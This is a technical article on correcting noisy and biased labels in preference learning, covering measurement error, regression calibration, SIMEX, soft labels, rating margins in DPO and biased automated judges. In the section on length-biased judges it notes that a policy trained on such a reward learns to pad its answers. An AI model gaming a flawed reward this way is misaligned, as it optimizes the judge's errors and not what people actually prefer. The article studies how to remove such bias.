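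A developer can use such scores as predictors, combining attribute ratings into one reward with weights fitted to the annotators' preferences. The developer can also train a reward model to reproduce the ratings, or use the gap between two ratings as a margin in the DPO loss, which sets how strongly the policy should favor the chosen response. Random error distorts the reward most when the scores are predictors, because it shifts weight from one attribute to another.

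### Noise in one feature moves weight to another

Let $X_1$ be the difference in quality between two responses and $X_2$ the difference in their lengths, each scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Their correlation is $\rho$. The strength of the annotators' preference is $Y=b_1X_1+b_2X_2+e$. Instead of $X_1$, we observe a judge's scores, which give $W=X_1+U$, where $U$ is classical error with variance $d$ and is unrelated to length. Length is known exactly.

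The least-squares weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy

$$(1+d)\,w_1+\rho\,w_2=b_1+\rho\,b_2,$$
$$\rho\,w_1+w_2=\rho\,b_1+b_2.$$

Multiplying the second equation by $\rho$ and subtracting it from the first removes $w_2$, and the solution is

$$w_1=b_1\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+d},\qquad w_2=b_2+b_1\,\frac{\rho\,d}{1-\rho^2+d}.$$

Suppose only quality matters, so $b_1=1$ and $b_2=0$, with $\rho=0.5$ and $d=0.5$. The fit gives quality a weight of 0.6 and length a weight of 0.2. Without length in the regression, quality would get a weight of 0.67, which is the reliability of the score. Controlling for length makes the attenuation worse because length accounts for part of the variation in quality, and the same noise is larger relative to what remains. If the correlation $\rho$ were 0.9, quality would get 0.28 and length 0.65.

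*Bayesian correction for covariate measurement error* (Bartlett and Keogh, 2016) describes the same problem in medical research, where controlling for a badly measured confounder removes only part of its influence. The leaked weight can also hide a real preference. If annotators dislike padding and the true weight on length is −0.2, the learned weight in this example is zero.

These are the best weights for predicting preferences from the noisy data. When two responses have the same score, the longer one is probably better, since length and quality are correlated in the dataset. But a policy can make its responses longer without making them better. At $\beta=0.2$, the learned weight of 0.2 multiplies the odds of a response by 2.7 for each standard deviation of extra length.

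Like the one-predictor result, these formulas are exact for linear fits and only approximate for a logistic fit to the annotators' choices. If everything is Gaussian, the variance of $X_1$ given the score and the length is $d(1-\rho^2)/(1-\rho^2+d)$, which is 0.3 here. This remaining uncertainty acts like the noise in the earlier formula for misjudged gaps. It divides both weights by about $\sqrt{1+0.3\,\pi b_1^2/8}$, so length still has a third of the weight of quality in these examples. With $b_1=1$, the weights fall slightly, to 0.57 and 0.19. With $b_1=3$, they are 1.25 and 0.42 instead of 1.8 and 0.6.

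Noise also hides part of the correlation that causes the leak. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026), a language model scores mathematical reasoning for correctness, efficiency and coherence, and combines the scores into a single utility. This utility correlates with length at only 0.23. If it contained noise with $d=0.5$, the correlation between true quality and length would be 0.28, and a regression on the utility and length would give length a weight of 0.10. (Mohsin and colleagues do not run such a regression, since their judge sets the weights itself.)

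When several attributes are noisy, weight tends to move from the badly measured ones to the well-measured ones they correlate with. If the true weights are $b$, the learned weights are $(\Sigma+D)^{-1}\Sigma b$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the true features and $D$ is the covariance matrix of the errors. $D$ need not be diagonal, since an annotator who is impressed by a response may overrate both its correctness and its coherence.

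### Regression calibration

In the example, regression calibration replaces the score $W$ with $0.6W+0.2X_2$, the expected true quality given the score and the length $X_2$. Regressing preference strength on this expected quality and length gives the true weights, 1 for quality and 0 for length.

The expectation must be conditional on length as well as the score. A developer who calibrates with the score alone would replace $W$ with $W/1.5$, which raises the weight on quality to 0.9 but leaves the weight on length at 0.2. Dividing the quality weight by the score's reliability gives the same result. The one-variable correction is therefore not enough when another feature correlates with quality.

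The calibration depends on the reliability of the score, which can be estimated from repeated scores. Bartlett and Keogh describe a simple version. The judge scores a random subset of the responses a second time, and a regression predicts the second score from the first score and length. Since the error in the second score is unrelated to either, the regression returns the weights 0.6 and 0.2. This works even if the two scores are not equally noisy. The calibration adds uncertainty, so confidence intervals should come from repeating both steps on resampled data.

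A reward model trained with squared error to predict ratings from text can perform a similar calibration. Its predictions approach the average rating for each text, which equals the true quality if the annotators' errors average to zero for every text. In that case, using the predictions as features in place of the raw ratings is a form of regression calibration. The predictions should come from a model trained on other responses, because a model can memorize the ratings it was trained on, including their errors.

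### Repeated scores as instruments

A second score can also serve as an instrument for the first. An instrument is a variable that is related to the true predictor but not to the error in its measurement, or to anything else that affects the outcome. With two scores $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no other features, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_2,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(W_2,W_1)}.$$

If the errors are independent, both covariances reflect only the true quality. With $b_1=1$, both are 1, so the slope is 1. Ordinary least squares divides by the variance of $W_1$, 1.5, and gets a slope of 0.67. To control for length, the developer first subtracts from each variable the part that length predicts. Both covariances are then 0.75, so quality again gets a weight of 1 and length gets zero.

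Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv proposed this approach in 2019 for experiments that researchers can repeat. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, extend it to measures from language models and other prediction methods. They split the data into independent parts, build a measure from each part, and use the measures as instruments for one another. When they reanalyzed a study of gendered speech in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects grew by 50 to 100%.

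The method fails if the two scores share errors. If the errors have covariance $c$, the slope in the one-feature example becomes $1/(1+c)$. When half of the error variance of 0.5 is common to both scores, $c = 0.25$ and the slope is 0.8. Regression calibration from the same two scores also gives 0.8, because both methods treat the shared error as quality. The two groups of language-model judges described earlier had error correlations of 0.21 and 0.56, which would give slopes of 0.90 and 0.78.

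Scores from repeated runs of one judge share all of its lasting biases. Canen and Enamorado assume this model error is zero, so their correction removes only random variation in a model's output. Using repeated runs as instruments therefore recovers the effect of the judge's long-run average score, which may differ from the effect of quality. Spicker, Wallace and Yi (2021), in *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error*, warn that an invalid instrument can cause a large bias even when the original measurement error caused a small one.

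### Simulation-extrapolation

Another correction, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), adds artificial noise to the scores and refits the model at several noise levels. At each level, the analyst averages the weights over many random draws so that the artificial noise adds little scatter. The analyst then fits a curve to show how the weights change with noise, and extends it back to zero noise to get the corrected weights.

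The table shows the expected weights in the example. The second-to-last column shows the weight obtained by extending a quadratic curve to zero noise, and the last column shows the true weight.

| Weight | Original noise | Twice the variance | Three times the variance | Quadratic estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, with no other feature | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Quality, with length included | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 1 |
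| Length | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |

For three equally spaced noise levels, the quadratic estimate is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. For quality alone, this gives $2.00-1.50+0.40=0.90$. A straight line fitted to the same values gives 0.79. Spicker and colleagues also list a curve of the form $a+b/(c+\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is the amount of added noise. This curve recovers the true weights exactly here because the weights in a linear regression follow a curve of this form.

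SIMEX requires the variance of the original noise, which determines how far back to extrapolate. It works with almost any fitting procedure, but each added noise level requires many new fits, which would take a lot of compute for a large reward model.

Simulation-extrapolation also has trouble when there are many features and only a few matter. Nghiem and Potgieter (2018), in *Simulation—Selection—Extrapolation*, consider fits that set most weights to zero. If an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero weight at even one noise level, its extrapolated weight is nonzero too, so the final model can include many irrelevant features. Before extrapolating, they select features using each one's weights across all the noise levels.

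### How well the corrections work

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* compares two of these methods in simulations with a linear outcome. Across the scenarios, the median bias was 1.4% for regression calibration and −12.8% for SIMEX. Most of the SIMEX bias probably comes from the choice of extrapolation curve, because at the study's baseline reliability of 0.625, a quadratic through three noise levels would give an estimate 13% too low.

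The study also applies both methods to real data on blood pressure and kidney function. In a survey of adults, where a single blood pressure reading had a reliability of 0.95, both raised the estimated effect from 0.87 to 0.93. In a sample of pregnant women, where the reliability was 0.6, regression calibration raised it from 1.18 to 2.04 and SIMEX raised it to only 1.67. The study recommends regression calibration when no error-free measurements are available.

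In logistic models, regression calibration works well for small effects and less well for large ones. Bartlett and Keogh compared regression calibration with a Bayesian method that models the outcome, the true predictor and the measurement error together. They simulated a yes-or-no outcome with two correlated predictors, one of them noisy, and included a second measurement of the noisy predictor for a random 10% of the cases.

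| True weight | Reliability | Regression calibration | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.91 | 2.01 |

Regression calibration underestimates large weights because it uses the right average for the true predictor but ignores the uncertainty around that average. Under the logistic curve, this uncertainty attenuates the estimate, as misjudged gaps do. For a true weight of 2 and a reliability of 0.5, the earlier formula predicts an estimate of about 1.5, a little below the simulated 1.64.

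This shortfall matters less for a reward than for a medical study. With Gaussian features and equally noisy scores, it shrinks every weight by the same factor. In the example with $b_1=3$, regression calibration would give quality a weight of 2.09 and length a weight of zero. The trade-off between the features is right, and a smaller $\beta$ can compensate for the smaller scale.

Spicker and colleagues also simulated a logistic model, with a smaller true weight of −0.5. Both regression calibration and SIMEX reduced the bias and estimated the outcome probabilities well.

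When a model is fitted to choices among three or more responses, an error in one response's score affects several comparisons at once, because the model compares each response's features with those of the others. If a judge overrates response A, A looks too good next to both B and C. Transport researchers face the same problem when they use inaccurate travel times to model how people choose routes or vehicles. In 2010, Joan Walker and coauthors addressed it with a model that treats the true travel time as unobserved and fits people's choices together with the noisy measurements.

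These tests used simulated, medical, political and transport data rather than reward models. The study of user engagement described earlier, which divided its estimates by the reliability, is closer to preference learning.

### Ratings as targets

Random error does less harm when a reward model learns to predict the ratings. As in linear regression, errors in the target that average to zero make the estimates more variable but don't bias them.

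Errors at the ends of a rating scale don't average to zero. On a scale from 0 to 4, errors can only lower the rating of a response that deserves a 4 and raise the rating of one that deserves a 0. If 20% of the ratings for each response are off by one point, the averages are 3.8 and 0.2, and the learned gap is 3.6 instead of 4.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared ratings with choices on the same prompts and responses, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a model must pick the better of two responses. Training on helpfulness ratings alone gave a score of 93.0, compared with 92.4 for training on all five rated attributes and 91.5 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the choices. Training on the helpfulness ratings first and then on the choices, with more weight on stronger preferences, worked best. It scored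 93.7, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1.

The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from noise, because a rating also contains more information than a choice. But ratings can miss small differences between responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Vote shares and soft labels

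If several annotators judge the same pair, the share of votes for $y_1$ can replace the single recorded choice. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls such shares soft preference labels. With a recorded share $\hat p$ and a learned reward gap $\Delta$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\hat p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This has the same form as label smoothing, but the weights come from actual votes rather than an assumed flip rate. The loss is linear in $\hat p$, so random variation in who voted averages out. Over many similar pairs, the loss is smallest at the log odds of the true share $p$, even if each pair has only a few votes.

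A developer who instead converts each share to log odds and uses the result as a regression target will exaggerate the gaps. The log odds function $\log(p/(1-p))$ curves upward above one half, and the variance of a share based on $n$ votes is $p(1-p)/n$. The Jensen gap is therefore about

$$\frac{2p-1}{2np(1-p)}.$$

With ten votes and a true share of 0.8, this bias is 0.19, compared with true log odds of 1.39. All ten votes go to the same response 11% of the time, which makes the log odds infinite. Adding half a vote to each side before taking log odds fixes both problems and brings the average in this example to 1.38.

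Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree exaggerates gaps much more. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected three to five judgments for most pairs, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped pairs where these differed by more than two points or their average rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of this increase is automatic, because the procedure removes the judgments that disagree.

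Under these rules, a pair with three judgments is kept only if all three favor the same response. If 70% of annotators prefer $y_1$, three annotators all choose $y_1$ 34.3% of the time and all choose $y_2$ 2.7% of the time, so $y_1$ wins 93% of the pairs that are kept. The fitted gap is 2.54, three times the true 0.85, because the odds that three matching votes favor $y_1$ are the cube of the odds that a single vote does. This has little effect on accuracy benchmarks such as RewardBench, which test only whether the right response scores higher. For a policy, tripling every gap is like dividing $\beta$ by three. Pairs judged by four or five annotators follow a different formula, so the filter also makes gaps inconsistent across pairs.

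*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* proposes a different use of vote shares. Its main method, GDPO, multiplies the policy's implied reward gap by $2\hat p-1$ inside the usual loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)\Delta\big).$$

An evenly split pair then has no influence on training, and a close pair has little. But the loss does not recover the true gap. When $n$ annotators vote on each pair, the chance of a given majority for $y_1$ and the chance of the same majority for $y_2$ differ by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^{n(2\hat p-1)}$. The pulls of these two results on $\Delta$ cancel when the factor equals $e^{(2\hat p-1)\Delta}$, which happens at

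$$\Delta=n\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The fitted gap is correct with one vote per pair and three times too large with three. It grows without limit as the shares become more accurate. A larger $\beta$ can partly offset this. In the paper's experiments on a planning dataset, GDPO did best at $\beta=0.3$ and DPO at $\beta=0.1$.

GDPO nevertheless produced better-rated text. On the planning data, its responses beat those of the larger model PaLM 2-L in 85.5% of comparisons, against 83.2% for DPO and 76.0% for the cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy version was on average the most accurate of the three at predicting which response was better. The paper attributes this mismatch between accuracy and text quality to decoding, because the trained models always wrote their most probable response. A policy that matches the preference probabilities can still assign its highest probability to a low-reward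 response of a kind that is common in the training data.

Another possible reason is that the cross-entropy loss learns smaller gaps, so its policy stays closer to the reference policy. Lowering $\beta$ would also move that policy further from the reference. The soft labels came from PaLM 2-L's confidence in each response, not from human votes, so the experiments don't test noise from small numbers of voters. PaLM 2-L also judged the final comparisons, so the win rates wouldn't reveal biases it has both as labeler and as judge.

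### Rating gaps as margins

Khorasani and colleagues, whose method appeared earlier, subtract a rating-based margin $m$ from the policy's implied reward gap. Without their noise scale, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m).$$

If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this loss is smallest when $\Delta$ equals the log odds of the choices plus $m$. A perfectly accurate margin therefore makes $\Delta$ twice the true gap. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately add ratings to choices in this way in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*. Their method, RDPO, trains the policy for the sum of the reward implied by the choices and a multiple of the rating. The margin is $(\beta/\beta_1)$ times the rating gap, where a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings.

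When the ratings are accurate and $\beta_1=\beta$, the policy's target reward doubles, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$. RDPO was the best method in three of six comparisons across three models and two benchmarks. Some of its advantage over DPO may come from its policy moving further from the reference, since both methods used $\beta=0.1$.

Viano and colleagues tested the effect of rating errors by swapping the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of pairs. With $\beta_1=1/40$, performance fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, but with $\beta_1=1/10$ it barely changed. The results were similar in a separate test that added Gaussian noise to the ratings.

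The difference follows from the formula for the target gap. Suppose a pair has a true gap of $\Delta^*$ but a rating gap of $-\Delta^*$. At $\beta_1=1/10$ the target is $\Delta^*-\Delta^*=0$, so the bad rating cancels the true preference. At $\beta_1=1/40$ the target is $\Delta^*-4\Delta^*=-3\Delta^*$, so the policy learns a strong preference for the worse response.

Viano and colleagues prove that, with the right $\beta_1$, which is proportional to the mean squared error of the rating gaps, RDPO's error bound is of the same order as the better of two bounds, one for learning from choices alone and one set by the accuracy of the ratings. Repeated ratings can be used to estimate the random part of this mean squared error, but not a bias that the ratings share. In their experiments, they tried five values of $\beta_1$ on one model and used the best one for the other models.

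Even errors that average to zero leave a Jensen gap when the margin is inside $\log\sigma$, just as noise in the policy's own likelihoods does. A second method from the same paper, ML-RDPO, avoids this by treating the rating gap as a target. It adds a squared-error term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta)+\frac{(g-\Delta)^2}{2V},$$

where $g$ is the rating gap and $V$ the variance of its error. Random errors in $g$ average out, and $V$ determines how much the ratings count compared with the choices. This requires ratings on the same scale as the rewards. If a rating point corresponds to only half a unit of reward, the squared term pulls every gap toward twice its true size.

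Ratings are most useful for pairs with large gaps. A vote carries information $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$ about the true gap $\Delta$, and a rating gap with noise variance $V$ carries $1/V$. With $V=1$, one rating gap is as informative as about 5 votes when the true gap is 1, and about 22 votes when it is 3. When the gap is large, nearly everyone prefers the same response, so each vote gives little information about how much better it is. For the same reason, the error bounds for learning from choices alone grow exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that the bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially if the rating errors are Gaussian and independent of the choices. In one test, ML-RDPO beat DPO even when only half of the training pairs had ratings.

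A rating gap $m$ can also multiply the loss instead of entering the sigmoid, giving $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$. This counts a strong preference as several votes. The loss is linear in $m$, so errors in $m$ average out if they are unrelated to the choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a reward model trained from scratch with this loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while subtracting $m$ inside the sigmoid gave 91.5, the same as ignoring it.

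*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tested the policies' own responses and found the reverse order. With a separate reward model as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B policies trained with subtracted rating gaps won 61.3% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while policies trained with multiplied losses won 53.7%. The two results are compatible because subtracting a margin enlarges the learned gaps, which can move a policy further toward good responses without making a reward model better at ranking pairs.

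### Scores that decide the winner

Preference labels sometimes come from scores. Mohsin and colleagues have their judge score several attempts at a problem and label the higher-scoring attempt as the winner. Errors in the scores can then flip the label, mostly in pairs whose true utilities are close. If each score had an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge would pick the wrong winner in 24% of pairs whose true utilities differ by 0.1, but in only 0.7% of pairs that differ by 0.35. In the second phase of their training, a quarter of the pairs have recorded score gaps below 0.15.

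The method also has the model rewrite weak attempts for up to five rounds and keeps a rewrite only if the score goes up. This favors rewrites that the judge happened to overrate.

Mohsin and colleagues prove that DPO recovers differences in utility exactly if the better attempt wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta U)$, where $\Delta U$ is the difference in utility. But the higher-scoring attempt always wins in their training pairs, so no pairs favor the lower-scoring attempt and limit the gap in learned reward. The learned reward they measured still rose roughly in line with utility, possibly because training was limited or the model generalized across similar problems.

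### Comparing the strength of preferences

Chittepu and colleagues avoid numerical ratings by asking which of two preferences is stronger. For example, an annotator might say that response A's advantage over B is larger than C's advantage over D. Their method, DPO-PoP, then uses the policy's current gap between C and D as the margin for A and B. Annotators who agree on which response is better may still use a rating scale differently, and these comparisons remove that source of error.

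DPO-PoP won 62.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO when existing ratings determined which of two randomly paired preferences was stronger. Using the rating gaps directly gave about the same win rate. In a second experiment, with 5,000 preferences, GPT-4.1 judged which preferences were stronger. DPO-PoP won 62.2%, compared with 56.9% when using the rating gaps. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 agreed with the order implied by the ratings 75.4% of the time.

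Chittepu and colleagues also flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the strength comparisons at random, and the win rate fell as more were flipped. A variant of the method that compares every preference with weaker ones classified 80% of test pairs correctly, against 71% for DPO, and its accuracy rose slightly even when half the comparisons were flipped. Flipping half of them at random leaves no information in the comparisons, so the gain in accuracy probably came from how the variant selects its training pairs.

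Another test flipped comparisons more often when the two preferences were similar in strength. The win rate of the random version stayed at 56% as the noise increased, then rose to 59% at the highest level. Chittepu and colleagues interpret this as robustness. But at the highest level, two preferences whose margins differ by 2 would keep their correct order only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The win rate may have held up because the comparisons contributed little in this test.

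## Systematic errors in automated judges

The corrections for noisy scores assumed that a judge's errors don't depend on the response, but automated judges' errors often do. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases: favoring longer answers, answers shown first, and answers from models similar to the judge.

### A judge that overrates long answers

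In a hypothetical set of response pairs that are equally good on average but differ in length, people slightly dislike padding and choose the longer response 45% of the time, while an automated judge chooses it 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the human choices gives longer responses a reward of $\log(45/55)=-0.20$ relative to shorter ones. Fitted to the judge's choices, it gives them +0.41, so a policy trained on that reward learns to pad.

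Unlike attenuation, this bias can go in either direction. A judge that scored long answers too low would have pushed the weight on length down. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) shows that when the judge's label is the outcome in a linear regression, the bias in the coefficients equals the coefficients from regressing the judge's errors on the same features. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of comparisons can still overstate one chatbot's win rate by 10 percentage points and understate another's by 10.

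If each run of the judge independently picks the longer response with probability 60%, averaging more runs still gives 60%. A majority vote can make the length bias worse. The majority of five runs picks the longer response 68% of the time, and the length bonus grows to 0.77.

Correcting for random flips also makes the error worse here, because it pushes vote shares further from an even split. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.2 would change 60% to 67%, which raises the length bonus from 0.41 to 0.69, although the true value is −0.20.

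### Why calibration is not enough

A judge that reports probabilities is calibrated if they match how often people choose the first response. For example, people choose the first response in 60% of the pairs to which the judge gives 60%. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a calibrated judge can still shift the fitted reward.

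Suppose response A is more accurate than response B in every pair and longer in half of them. People choose A 50% of the time when it is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter. A judge that ignores length and always gives A a 60% chance of being chosen is perfectly calibrated. A reward fitted to the human choices penalizes the longer response by 0.42, while a reward fitted to the judge's probabilities gives length no weight.

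Let $\delta$ be the judge's probability minus the human one, and let $x$ be the difference in features between the two responses. The judge's labels bias the fitted weights whenever the average of $\delta x$ is nonzero. A calibrated judge can still cause this bias, because calibration only makes $\delta$ average to zero among pairs with the same judge probability. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.1 when A is longer ($x=1$) and −0.1 when A is shorter ($x=-1$), so $\delta$ averages to zero but $\delta x$ averages to 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by the average slope of the logistic curve, about 0.24, gives the error of 0.42 in the length weight.

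The choice of pairs to label can also keep a judge's errors from canceling. In active learning, a developer collects labels for the comparisons expected to be most informative. Suppose a judge picks the longer response 10 percentage points too often on coding prompts and 10 points too rarely on all others. These errors cancel overall if half the pairs come from coding prompts. If active learning selects 80% of the pairs from coding prompts, the judge picks the longer response 6 points too often overall.

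### Correcting with a small human sample

A small sample of trusted human labels can remove the bias. The judge labels a large pool of $N$ pairs. People label $n$ other pairs, drawn at random from the same population, and the judge labels those too. With $Z=1$ if a person chooses the longer response and $\hat Z=1$ if the judge does, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{\text{pool}}\hat Z+\frac1n\sum_{\text{sample}}(Z-\hat Z).$$

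Suppose a judge picks the longer response in 60% of the pool and 62% of the sample, while people pick it in 46% of the sample. The judge's rate in the sample is 16 percentage points higher than people's, so subtracting 16 points from 60% gives an estimate that people would pick the longer response in 44% of the pool.

The expected value of $\hat p$ is $\mathbb{E}[\hat Z]+\mathbb{E}[Z]-\mathbb{E}[\hat Z]=\mathbb{E}[Z]$, so the estimate is unbiased. Because the sample is random, the judge's average error in the sample matches its average error in the pool, apart from chance variation. The proof requires no assumptions about the judge, so its errors may depend on length or anything else.

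Survey statisticians have used estimators of this kind since the 1970s. Anastasios Angelopoulos and coauthors applied the idea to machine-learning predictions in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Design-based supervised learning, from Naoki Egami and coauthors, extends it to human samples drawn with known but unequal probabilities. For regression, Ludwig and coauthors regress the judge's labels on the features, regress the judge's errors on the same features in the human sample, and subtract the second set of coefficients from the first. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but their bias result requires a minus.) When the judge's scores are predictors instead of outcomes, researchers can use the human sample for regression calibration.

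The variance of the corrected estimate, which Dorner and colleagues also give, is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z-\hat Z)}{n}.$$

With a large pool, only the second term matters. An estimate from the human labels alone would have variance $\mathrm{Var}(Z)/n$, so the correction helps only if the difference between human and judge choices varies less than the human choices do. When the judge's choices vary about as much as people's, the correlation between the two must be above one half.

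In the length example, suppose the judge and people agree on 75% of pairs. The difference between their choices then has a variance of $0.25-0.15^2=0.23$, against 0.25 for the human choices alone, so using the judge helps only as much as collecting 9% more human labels. At 65% agreement, the variance of the difference is 0.33, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

Multiplying both judge averages by a weight avoids this loss. With a large pool, the best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\hat Z)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat Z)$, and the variance becomes $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge choices. Using the judge then reduces variance as much as adding 40% more human labels at 75% agreement, and 12% more at 65%.

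Randomness in human votes limits $\rho$ even for an ideal judge. If the longer response is better by 1 in half of the pairs and worse by 1 in the other half, each vote has a 73% chance of going to the better response. A judge that output these probabilities exactly would have a squared correlation of only 0.21 with a single vote, so using it would help as much as collecting 27% more human labels.

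### Debiased DPO

The same correction works on a loss. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, train image generators with

$$\text{average over all pairs of }\ell(\hat Z)\;+\;\text{average over human-labeled pairs of }\big[\ell(Z)-\ell(\hat Z)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the DPO loss for a given label. For any policy, the expected value of this sum is the loss on human labels.

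Because $\ell$ is linear in the label, the method amounts to ordinary training with adjusted labels. Pairs without a human label keep the judge's label $\hat Z$, while pairs with a human label $Z$ get $\hat Z+k(Z-\hat Z)$, where $k$ is the total number of pairs divided by the number with human labels. With $k=4$, a pair on which the judge chose the first image and a person chose the second gets a label of $1+4(0-1)=-3$. As with the negative votes in robust DPO, a flexible model could lower its loss without limit by memorizing such pairs. Pham and colleagues filled half of each training batch with human-labeled pairs, which reduced $k$ to 2 and the label to −1.

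The experiment used 5,000 image pairs from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. People had labeled 1,250 of them, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL labeled the other 3,750. The model agreed with human choices about 83% of the time. The table shows the average PickScore, a learned measure of how much people like an image, for two versions of Stable Diffusion. Scores varied by about 0.01 to 0.02 between random seeds.

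| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 judge, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

For the smaller model, adding uncorrected judge labels was worse than leaving them out. Label smoothing and a method that guards against worst-case noise also scored below the corrected loss. In a blind comparison, human raters preferred the corrected model's images to the uncorrected model's 57% of the time for visual quality and 54% of the time overall, excluding ties. On a second dataset, where the judge agreed with people about 93% of the time, the correction raised PickScore by only 0.02 to 0.03 because there was little bias to remove.

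The judge must not have been trained on the human labels used to correct it. A judge that has memorized those labels makes few errors on the human-labeled sample, so the correction is too small. When Pham and colleagues used the model under training as the judge, the correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84.

The human sample must also represent the pairs that the judge labels. When the human labels come from another source, such as an existing dataset, Xia and colleagues weight each human-labeled pair by how much more likely it is in the judge's pool than in the human data. In their error bound, mistakes in these weights matter less when the judge and people rarely disagree. They tested the method on summaries, with a judge altered to favor length until it agreed with the target labels only 63% of the time. Training with the correction did better than mixing the labels, although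 the "human" labels in this test came from another model, Claude Haiku 5.5. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* addresses unrepresentative human ratings in system evaluation. Its estimates are valid if either the weights or a separate model that predicts human ratings is good enough.

### Position effects and DIAL

Swapping the order of two responses allows a developer to remove position bias without any human labels. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, write the log odds that a judge chooses response $i$ over response $j$ as

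$$s_i-s_j+ab,$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for each response, $b$ is its preference for the first position, and $a$ is 1 if $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. The judge described earlier, which picked $y_1$ 80% of the time when it came first and 60% when it came second, has log odds of 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum gives a score gap of 0.90, and half their difference gives $b=0.49$.

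We can estimate $b$ from some datasets even if every pair appears in only one order. If the judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, the scores cancel and the three log odds sum to $3b$. But limited attention can also make the sum nonzero, so showing each pair in both orders is safer.

Averaging a judge's choice rates over the two orders treats both positions equally but distorts the gaps between scores. With a position bias of $b=1.5$, a gap of 1 becomes 0.62 and a gap of 2 becomes 1.37. These averages don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which gaps add, because two gaps of 1 would then total about 1.25 instead of 1.37. DIAL avoids the problem by estimating $b$ and the scores together.

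Scores without position bias still contain the judges' other biases. DIAL therefore combines the scores from many judges into a consensus and uses human comparisons to adjust it. The simplest version assumes that human scores are a multiple of the consensus, so only the multiplier has to be learned from human comparisons. An adaptive version also uses the comparisons to change the consensus itself. It chooses how much to rely on the judges by estimating how well each setting predicts human choices left out of the fit.

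Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges. When only 5% of the comparisons appeared in swapped order, a fit that ignored order and judge identity became much less accurate, while DIAL stayed stable. On Chatbot Arena data for 20 chatbots, DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human rankings even with few human comparisons. Human comparisons alone didn't reliably give finite scores until there were 800. With only 2,000 judge comparisons, the simple version barely improved as human labels accumulated, but the adaptive version kept improving. These experiments gave each chatbot one score, which is easier than scoring new responses.

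### Choosing which pairs to label

People don't have to label a simple random sample. The developer can send them some pairs more often than others, provided that every pair has a known, nonzero chance $\pi$ of selection. In the form given by Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, the correction replaces each judge label with

$$\hat Z+\frac{S}{\pi}(Z-\hat Z),$$

where $S$ is 1 if people label the pair and 0 otherwise. Since $S/\pi$ averages to 1, the expected value is $Z$.

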